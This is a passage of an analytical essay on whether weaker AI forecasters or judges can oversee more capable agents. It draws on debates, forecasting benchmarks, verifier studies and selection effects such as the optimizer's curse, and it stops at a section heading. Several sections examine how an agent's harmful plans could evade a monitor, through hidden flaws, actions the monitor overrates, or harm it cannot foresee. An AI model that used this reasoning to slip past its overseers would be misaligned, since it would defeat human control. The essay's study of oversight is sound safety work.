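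Alfour answered with his own mechanism, in which a developer trains the planner on increasingly hard real-world tasks. The planner picks up rules of thumb along the way, and eventually has enough to start finding new ones quickly by itself, without waiting for training to build them into its weights. In his example, it searches the internet for teaching methods and tries ten, only the last of which works. Rules found this way depend more on the planner's interactions with the world than on the goal its developers trained it on, so nobody can predict what it will do with them.

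Christiano replied that this still did not put the supervisor at a disadvantage. In his plan, the supervisor would be part of the planner's network and would learn from the same data, including the results of all ten experiments. If the planner used a calculator, both would see the answer. As with epistemic dominance, the supervisor would only have to know what the planner knew. He saw his research as addressing cases where the planner understands something that the supervisor fails to use.

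Alfour ended with a different objection. He expected the planner to become entangled with its surroundings, such as notes it had left on the internet, tools it had built and other programs. Over time more of the thinking would happen in this larger system, so a supervisor that knew everything the planner knew would know less and less about what was going to happen. Christiano accepted part of this. He said that, in principle, an AI with only pencil and paper could end up deliberately taking power from humanity without any internal representation of the fact. But he thought Alfour had only moved the problem, because someone still had to explain why the larger system would be hard to align. He added that people would judge the planner's actions partly by whether they led to such a system. They ran out of time before resolving the question.

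I think Christiano was right that the story assumes what it needs to show. The ability to plan years ahead must have a source, and Alfour never found one that the supervisor couldn't also use.

But the reply depends on the developer giving the forecaster everything that the agent gets. A grid company that chose a small or old forecaster would not be doing so. A gap in foresight also opens if the agent learns from ten experiments and nobody passes the results to the forecaster, or if both can look many steps ahead but only the agent has the computing time to do it. Christiano gave reasons to think that a developer can prevent such a gap, but he didn't argue that a forecaster can work despite one.

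Alfour's later objection also applies to cases outside his story about foresight. If harm comes from a system that the planner doesn't understand, neither the planner nor the supervisor foresees it, so making the supervisor as capable as the planner doesn't help.

### How far ahead anyone can see

The agent may be able to foresee less than the story suggests. If nobody can predict what an action will do in three years, a brilliant agent and a mediocre forecaster are equally ignorant about it, and the first premise fails for predictions that far ahead.

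The best-known evidence comes from sociology. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 research teams the records of several thousand American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions of grades and material hardship had only about a fifth less squared error than guessing the average for everyone, and the best predictions of the other four outcomes had about a twentieth less. Complex machine learning models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family.

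This suggests that two forecasters with the same records would make about equally poor predictions, even if one were far more sophisticated. It doesn't show how they would compare if one had better records. A teacher who saw the child every day might have predicted the grades quite well. An agent that has spent years running a grid could have the same advantage over a forecaster that has only read the records.

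The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the general argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI will far surpass people at many technical tasks, but they expect greater skill to bring diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation gives a large advantage days to weeks ahead, but beyond that even the best system can do little better than the seasonal average.

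In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each period. Suppose they double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches a certain size. If the agent's measurements are 1,000 times as precise as the forecaster's, the agent's error needs about ten more doublings to reach that size, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. So the agent can see about 20 days further ahead. To gain another 20 days, its measurements would have to be a million times as precise as the forecaster's. An enormous advantage in skill or data therefore gives the agent only a modest, fixed lead in time. That lead can still be enough to do harm if the trouble starts just after the forecaster's view ends.

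Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the tests Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. They infer that long-term decisions, such as those of executives and politicians, depend less on quick information processing than medicine does. This seems to me their weakest evidence. Boards and voters may not pick the people who would do the job best. And we can't infer much from differences among Swedish men about a system that processes information thousands of times faster than any of them.

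Their point about training is stronger, and it bears on the third step of Alfour's story. Suppose an agent learns only from the final result of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The agent will finish, and learn from, about 36% of 20-step plans but only about 0.6% of 100-step plans. It would therefore struggle to learn year-long planning by practising it. It would more likely extend what it had learned from shorter tasks, and a forecaster could in principle do the same.

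A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it an advantage, not to be better at long-range strategy in general, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. Their evidence concerns what usually happens, which is not enough for a forecaster that has to catch the exceptions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the idea of a ceiling testable in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and used simple software.

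### AI models against expert forecasters

AI models have improved quickly at forecasting since then. Epoch AI describes the main test, ForecastBench, in which models estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. The benchmark compares the models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

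The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

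AI systems matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

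Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a separate contest with fresh human forecasts each season. Wilson (2026) reported the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
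| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

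These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since matching humans is not outperforming them. But the results would be the same whether AI were about to stop at the human level or about to pass it.

The case that forecasting is near its limit rests partly on a 2010 study of prediction markets by Daniel Reeves and colleagues. The markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which might mean that the simple models were already close to the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answers that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain. Politics has no such rules. The markets in the sports study improved on a coin toss by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals, mostly on political questions, improve on it by 0.13.

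Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, but even then he expects only moderate gains. He made three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster might be, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. Suppose a prediction market run by very good human forecasters gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen. On his estimates, the best possible AI would on average assign it a probability between 54% and 62%.

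### What the benchmarks leave out

AI models have become more accurate forecasters as their general capability has risen. On the scale in Alexander's *Astral Codex Ten* essay, GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scores 0. The best model of mid-2026 scores about 20 without extra equipment, and professional forecasters score about 35. De Neufville changed his mind partly because models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which suggested to him that they could reason near the limits of human knowledge.

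An older forecaster will therefore tend to foresee less than a current agent. At 2025's rate of improvement, a model two years out of date would be about 0.032 Brier points behind, more than the gap between the best model and the superforecasters that October. This supports the first premise, at least until progress levels off. Searching for news, splitting a question into smaller ones and combining several models can make up part of the difference. Systems that do all three reach about 30 on Alexander's scale, a gain half as large as that from three years of better models. Alexander's numbers are approximate, and some are guesses.

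Adding more forecasters doesn't seem to help in the same way. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to judging an agent's proposals. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the claim of parity because the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024 and most were made by people working alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. The Metaculus results largely answer its objection, because the professionals there make new forecasts every season.

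Good Judgment's other complaint is harder to dismiss. On market questions the models can see the market's price, and an earlier model's answers followed that price almost exactly (correlation 0.994). In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked every entrant on ForecastBench in August and, after allowing for the number of entrants, found none that reliably beat the price it had received. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching a good market is useful, but no market quotes a price for what will happen if the grid agent postpones work on three transformers, so the forecaster would have to work that out itself.

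The contests also mostly cover short horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers skew towards the shortest horizons, which is unavoidable when the benchmark is young. So we know most about forecasting over the horizons where Barak and Edelman expected skill to help, and little about forecasting years ahead, as in Alfour's story.

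Even perfect evidence of a ceiling on average accuracy wouldn't settle the first premise. Of the grid's 1,000 monthly actions, ten are harmful. A forecaster that knows only this gives every action a 1% chance of harm, and its Brier score is about 0.01. An agent that knows exactly which ten are harmful scores 0. The difference is half the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025, which the models closed within a year. Yet the overseer wants to know which actions are harmful, and this small difference in score separates an agent that can identify all ten from a forecaster that can't distinguish them from the rest.

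### Steering instead of predicting

An agent may also be able to achieve a distant result without foreseeing the path to it. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict the board position at move 40, and Deep Blue couldn't search that far ahead. It was still likely to win, because it would choose a good reply to whatever its opponent did. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees all winter without forecasting the weather.

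The advantage can be large. Suppose the grid's reserve of power drifts up or down at random by about one unit a day. After 100 days it will typically be about ten units from where it started, since random drift grows with the square root of time. An agent that cancels each day's drift the next morning keeps the reserve within about one unit of its starting level, even on day 100, without ever predicting more than a day ahead. A limit on how far ahead the agent can predict the reserve therefore doesn't limit how long it can control it, and the evidence from families, elections and weather comes from cases where the forecasters had no control.

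Barak and Edelman could reply that people can steer too. They compare an AI that has long-term goals with people assisted by capable short-term AI systems, and such people would notice the drift and counter it. That seems right if they know which way to steer, but it is less reassuring if they haven't noticed that the AI is steering.

An agent that steers toward a harmful result has to keep acting, which gives a forecaster with a veto the chance to block each new action. If the agent pursues the result over 100 days, one of its actions must be the last one needed. If the harm follows that action within a day, even a forecaster that can see only one day ahead has a chance to predict it. Steering may therefore reduce the foresight needed to stop the harm as well as the foresight needed to cause it.

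That works only if refusing the last action still prevents the harm. Sometimes earlier actions have already made the harm certain, as when years of overheating have ruined a transformer's insulation. Or they may have left the overseer with no good choice. In August, with the three neglected transformers about to fail, the grid agent proposes to cut off half the city to save the other half. The one-day forecaster correctly predicts that the whole city will go dark if the overseer refuses. The forecaster rightly approves the action, but the approval in March caused the damage.

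## Whether judging a plan is easier than finding one

The forecaster that approved the March delay had to spot the danger unaided. People who trust weaker forecasters think they can do this more often than that story suggests, because finding the fault in a finished plan usually takes less skill than making the plan. If judging is generally that much easier, the second premise of the argument rarely holds, because most harmful plans will look harmful even to a forecaster that could not have thought of them.

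### Quick to check, slow to find

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. Suppose part of the grid has 60 switches, each open or closed, and an operator wants a setting that keeps every line below its limit. There are 2^60 possible settings, about a billion billion, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. But checking whether a proposed setting works takes only a single calculation of the power flows.

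Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NP. Roughly, these are the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes far easier than finding one.

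The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this tells us little about problems in general, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of whether a computer program ever stops running. It is trivial to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. A programmer can stick to programs she understands, but a judge, like a forecaster, has to assess whatever it is given.

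Christiano answered that the judge can reject an answer that is hard to check. If he asked for a program that stops, and somebody sent one that stops only on finding a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he would send it back and ask for one that more obviously stops. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile is barely over six inches takes very precise instruments, but it is easy to ask for a taller one.

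For a forecaster, this means rejecting any action whose effects it can't follow, including some harmless ones. Many websites do something similar when they let users format comments with a few simple codes but not with arbitrary web code, because it is hard to tell whether such code is harmless. Those users lose little, but a grid company could lose much more, since its agent's most valuable ideas may be ones that nobody can explain, like the odd switching pattern. Refusal also protects the judge only from plans that it knows it doesn't understand. Wentworth was more worried about plans that seem clear but contain a trick, especially if they have been chosen to pass the check.

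Another participant made the formal point that if both sides face the same yes-or-no question, judging can't be harder than solving, because the judge can always ignore the proposed solution and work out the answer from scratch. That is true, but it only helps a judge with enough ability and computing power to solve the problem, and a weaker forecaster may have neither.

### Chips, chairs and refrigerators

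Christiano's view rests more on experience than on complexity theory. He has written that checking is much easier than creating in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she would never have had. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains experimental results is far easier than inventing the theory. A buyer can tell whether a graphics chip is good without knowing how to make one.

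Christiano attaches a condition to several of these examples. The chip is clearly easier to judge than to design if the buyer can run it. Judging a machine-learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, for example from somebody who has repeated the experiment. Software is easier to judge if the judge can use it and has clear explanations and good tests from its author. In these cases the judge learns by trying the thing out, whereas a forecaster is needed because nobody can safely try the action. Christiano thinks judging a chip's design on paper is almost certainly easier than producing it, but says he has less first-hand experience of that.

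Wentworth thinks people are poor judges even of things they use every day. He has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only then worked out that the screen was in the wrong place and he had been bending his neck to see it. He believes that chairs, keyboards and most other products have similar faults. In his view, you can safely pay someone else for the qualities you can check, but these seldom include all the ones that matter to you. A critic replied that the main thing about a chair is that you can sit on it, which is easy to check, and that people gain a great deal from products they couldn't make.

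One participant in these debates pointed out that choosing a refrigerator is not a computational problem. We can write down what counts as a solution to the 60 switches, but nobody can write down a formula that scores a refrigerator by how well it serves the buyer's long-term interests. With such a formula, choosing would be easy, since the buyer could score every model in the shop and take the best. So the hard part is knowing what to look for. Buyers in the 1950s could see that the milk stayed cold, but they would not have thought to ask about chlorofluorocarbons.

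Wentworth makes the same argument about experts. Outsiders often can't tell a good expert from a bad one, because much of an expert's skill is knowing which questions to ask. A forecaster's developers can supply some of the questions, as Chen and colleagues did with their list of safety rules, but such a list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

Wentworth says it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given program is secure. Christiano agrees, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a reviewer has to look everywhere, but he thinks a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it. He looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after somebody showed it to them. He asked for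 examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise even after they are pointed out.

Wentworth replied that if such flaws were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of examples proves little. Christiano answered that we could look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, a person who finds a weakness can also prove it by breaking in, even if the judge can't follow the argument that the program is vulnerable.

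Most long-term effects have no such test. An engineer who doubts that postponing maintenance in March will leave a city without power in August can't wait until August to find out. A simulation can replace a real test, but only if the engineer has reason to trust it under those conditions.

### One route to harm, or every route

Confirming a flaw is a very different task from finding it when the question is what an action will cause. Someone can show that an action can lead to a blackout by describing one sequence of events that ends that way, but to show that the action is safe, they have to rule out every such sequence.

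Suppose the grid agent proposes to open a line, and this is dangerous only if a certain three of the remaining 60 lines fail at once. A forecaster that knows which three can run one simulation and see the blackout. A forecaster that doesn't know has 34,220 combinations of three lines to try, which takes nine and a half hours at one second each. If the danger requires five failures, there are 5,461,512 combinations, and trying them all takes about two months. (Grid operators routinely check what happens if any single component fails. For these lines, that would take a minute.)

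In complexity theory terms, harm here resembles a problem in NP, and safety resembles one in co-NP, where a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may not. An agent that honestly proposes a safe action may therefore have no quick way to prove that it is safe, just as the honest agent in Arbital's example could not prove that its string was random.

Some harms are hard to demonstrate briefly. If a new pricing rule would gradually lead traders to hold back electricity when the city needs it most, the case against the rule depends on a long series of claims about human behaviour, and a weak forecaster could reasonably doubt each one.

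Even when a short demonstration exists, somebody has to find it. A weak forecaster can confirm that the failure of three particular power lines causes a blackout, but working out which three to test may take as much skill as the agent's own planning. Christiano expects other AI systems to do much of this search. One reader objected that the process never ends, because each time an AI points out a flaw and the developers fix it, they still don't know whether any flaws remain. That seems right if the aim is certainty. But if a capable searcher looks hard and finds nothing, that is some evidence of safety, provided that the searcher would have reported any flaw it found.

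Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how many flaws a judge has to catch. Wentworth said that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. He said that to delegate work, we only need a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

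Whether a meaningful chance of catching each harmful action is enough depends on how many such actions a plan needs. Suppose a forecaster catches 30% of harmful actions. If a plan needs ten of them, and the chances of catching them are independent, the forecaster will catch at least one 97% of the time. If the plan needs only one, the forecaster will miss it 70% of the time. Christiano's standard therefore suits harm that builds up over many actions, as long as the forecaster doesn't miss them all for the same reason, but not harm from a single action, such as a switching command that blacks out a city.

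### Judging the first step

In the switching problem, the judge sees a complete solution, but a forecaster usually sees only a single action and has to work out its consequences, which can be much harder.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* mathematically analyzes judges that can tell whether a partial text can still be extended into a complete one that meets certain requirements. With the help of such a judge, a language model can solve some problems that would otherwise be intractable.

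If a lock with a ten-digit code reveals only whether the whole code is right, a thief may need ten billion tries to open it. If it reveals after each digit whether the code is right so far, the thief needs at most 100.

A forecaster that could always tell whether a good outcome was still possible after an action would make almost any agent a good planner, because the agent could suggest actions at random and keep those the forecaster approved. Building such a forecaster therefore can't be much easier than building a good planner. This matters most when forecasts serve as rewards, since the overseer then needs to know how much good each action will do. To veto an action, the overseer only needs to judge whether it will do harm, which may be much easier.

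### Language models that check each other's answers

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished between a model's ability to produce an answer, to tell good answers from bad ones, and to write a critique explaining what is wrong. Their models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. Even the large models seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques didn't mention. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters for a forecaster, because an overseer can check an explanation of how a plan would cause harm much more easily than a warning that gives no explanation.

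Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested what happens when the model that writes the answers becomes stronger. They used 15 language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. The judges did not see the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so the results are about checkable answers, not forecasts.

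Most judges recognised correct answers well, whichever model had written them, but they caught far fewer wrong answers when the writer was a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed a similar decline in all three subjects. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easier to spot. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound.

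This decline doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. Suppose a weak model gets 50 out of 100 answers wrong, and the judge catches 68% of those errors and misses 16. A strong model gets only 10 out of 100 wrong, and the judge catches 17% of those and misses about eight. About half as many errors get past the judge, even though it catches a much smaller share of them, because the strong model makes fewer.

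But that reassurance applies only to honest mistakes. An agent with goals its overseers don't share will not propose fewer harmful actions just because it has become more capable, so the fall from 68% to 17% would not be offset by a fall in harmful proposals. The models in the experiment also weren't trying to fool anyone.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were judging. On hard problems, this led them to reject some correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the judge's own solution in 39% of the rejections they examined. For a judge that works this way, judging is about as hard as solving. Judging had an advantage in the switching problem because there was a separate, quick way to check an answer, which many problems lack.

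More capable judges did better overall, but how much better depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard problems in the other two subjects extra ability made almost no difference. GPT-4o was better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering other models' answers, but its advantage shrank when the answers came from strong models, because neither judge then caught many errors. A better forecaster might therefore help a grid company least when the agent it judges is highly capable.

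Training a model to judge may help more than making it larger. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how small models trained to judge have come to outperform leading general models that are only instructed to do so. This fits with the good results of Chen and colleagues' small forecaster. But developers have to train a judge on the work of existing models, and the next agent may make different mistakes.

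### How little a weak judge saves in an audit

A grid company will also want to know how often its agent's actions do harm. Counting the forecaster's verdicts on every action is much cheaper than having engineers thoroughly investigate a random sample, but the count is biased. Statisticians can combine the two methods by comparing the forecaster's verdicts with the engineers' findings on the sample, then subtracting the estimated bias from the overall count.

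Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even an unlimited supply of its verdicts can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Here, the true labels are the engineers' findings. The proof covers every unbiased method that relies on a plain random sample and yes-or-no verdicts.

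How much a judge reduces the need for true labels depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the best method needs 1 − ρ² times as many true labels as would be needed without the judge. Let *b* be the share of the model's outputs that are good, and *a* the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. Dorner and colleagues showed that if *a* is at least one half but no greater than *b*, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

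The forecaster that catches nine of the ten harmful actions each month and blocks about 50 of the 990 harmless ones is right about 95% of the time. The agent's own score is 99%, which is higher, because 990 of its 1,000 actions are harmless, so the limit applies. Here ρ² is about 0.13, so an audit that would need 1,000 investigations without the forecaster needs about 870 with it.

To save much more, the forecaster would have to make far fewer mistakes than the agent. If it makes a fraction ε as many, Dorner and colleagues show that the number of true labels needed can fall by a factor of at most 2/ε. Cutting 1,000 investigations to 100 would therefore require a forecaster that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the agent, or two in every 1,000 actions, whereas the forecaster in the example makes about 50.

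The savings were also small in practice. On a broad multiple-choice exam and a test of chatbots, they stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

A weak judge can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks two agents on 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Both agents are right on the same 80 questions, and each is also right on some of the other 20. The judge marks those extra right answers wrong, so the agent with more of them gets the lower score.

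| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 |
| First agent | 85 | 95 |
| Second agent | 95 | 85 |

The second agent is better, but the judge gives it a lower mark because the judge counts a correct answer as a mistake whenever its own answer is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, the better agent always gets the lower mark when the agents are right on every question the judge gets right. A company that chose between agents on the forecaster's marks could pick the worse one.

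The theorem limits how much auditing a forecaster can save, not how many harmful actions it can veto. The forecaster in the example still stops nine out of ten, however little it helps the auditors. The theorem is also compatible with Christiano's view, since Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks that are substantially easier to judge than to do. But a company can't know whether its forecaster stops nine in ten without checking some actions by other means, and the theorem shows that a weak forecaster won't reduce that work much. When harm takes years to appear, the engineers can't observe it in time either, so their findings are partly forecasts too.

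### Predicting which research will work

Some experiments have come closer to real forecasting by asking models which of two research ideas will work better. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did this in 2025 with pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods of getting a model to break its rules. They knew which idea had done better from the experiments in those papers. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended.

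The trained system picked the better idea 77% of the time, while leading general models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance. In language processing, where Wen and colleagues also tested human experts, the system scored 64.4% and the experts 48.9%. The system scored 63.6% on new, unpublished ideas, including some written by an AI.

This result is encouraging for specialised forecasters, because a record of what happened to thousands of earlier ideas was more useful than o3's general ability. It also shows that such a forecaster needs a record of that kind. AI researchers can build one because they can try an idea in days or weeks and publish the result, but no grid company has a record of 6,000 actions paired with their effects ten years later.

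In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement about AI safety research, where there is often no result to check against. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model passes on a pair if it prefers the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

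The team estimates that the researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. A model guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so most of these results are hard to tell from guessing. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

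Some of these judges were newer and generally more capable than Opus 4.6, yet they couldn't reliably pick out its better proposals. This suggests that general capability doesn't guarantee good judgement. Opus 4.6 may not have been able to identify its better proposals either, so the result doesn't show that it had information the judges lacked.

Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

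A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before their discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Their first opinions agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

A more serious problem with treating the experts as the standard is that a model that disagrees with them may be right about what would happen. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study could not predict which ideas would work, so a model that copied them perfectly would have forecast no better than chance.

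## How selection by the agent brings out the forecaster's errors

In the tests of AI judges described so far, the proposals had not been selected for the judge's approval. In practice, a forecaster's ratings usually influence which actions are proposed or taken. The overseer may take whichever action has the best forecast, a blocked agent may revise its plan and try again, and training may reward whatever the forecaster rates highly. These all create selection pressure that favours actions the forecaster overrates. According to the third premise of the argument, this pressure will eventually lead the agent to plans whose harm the forecaster can't predict.

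### Choosing the best of 1,000 forecasts

Suppose the grid agent suggests 1,000 actions to improve next year's operations, and the overseer picks the one with the best forecast. The true values of these actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast is the true value plus an error. The errors are independent of the true values and follow the same bell curve, so the forecaster is right on average.

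Adding two independent quantities adds their variances, so the forecasts have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the highest forecast averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of that forecast, and the chosen action's true value averages about 2.3.

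*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three actions are all worth zero, and an analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed some of their simulated figures, confirmed that this overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, presumably because errors then less often determine which action has the highest estimate.

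Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. According to a review in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made money while groups of six or seven lost it, so the problem gets worse as the number of candidates rises.

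Choosing by forecast is still much better than choosing at random, because it yields an action worth 2.3, while a random action is worth 0 on average. An overseer who knows how large the errors are can halve every forecast, which removes the disappointment and leaves the ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind.

People often think they have dealt with the problem when they haven't. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers from a leading management journal that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two used a method prone to the winner's curse. The usual defences were an accurate and well-calibrated model, data from randomised trials, or data set aside for testing. Bastani and colleagues show that no combination of these is enough.

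The forecaster's capability matters here if we measure it by the size of its errors.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Best of 1,000 forecasts | True value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The least accurate forecaster gives the most impressive forecast and leads to the worst result. Even so, the action chosen using its forecasts is worse than the average action only about 5% of the time. If all errors were like these, selection would cost the grid company some money but would rarely cause a disaster.

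### Errors that come with a benefit

Errors in forecasts of harm are probably more serious, because harmful actions often have benefits too. Postponing maintenance, for example, saves money. A forecaster that predicts the saving but not the danger will rate postponement above a plan that pays for the maintenance on time.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates are shortcuts like this, and their visible benefits add 2 points to their forecasts. Everything else stays the same, with errors as large as the differences in true value. An overseer who picked at random would get a shortcut 1% of the time, while one who picked the candidate with the best forecast would get one about a third of the time.

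A few very large errors also do more damage than many small ones. Suppose instead that one action in 1,000 confuses the forecaster into adding 20 points to its forecast. If the agent picks the action with the highest forecast out of 100, that action is worth about 1.6 on average. If it picks from 1,000, the action is worth only about 1.0. The larger search gives a worse result because it is more likely to include one of the confusing actions, which always gets the highest forecast.

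*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of extreme selection depends on whether the forecaster's errors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, as with personal wealth. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the actions with the very highest forecasts are on average worth no more than actions picked at random. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, harder selection keeps finding better actions, without limit if the true values have no upper bound.

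Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores that two small reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Developers train reward models to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for overrated texts found only modest gains. These results are encouraging for those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true values, as the reassuring theorem requires. They also warn that errors in future reward models may be heavy-tailed, because many real-world quantities are.

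### Trying again after a veto

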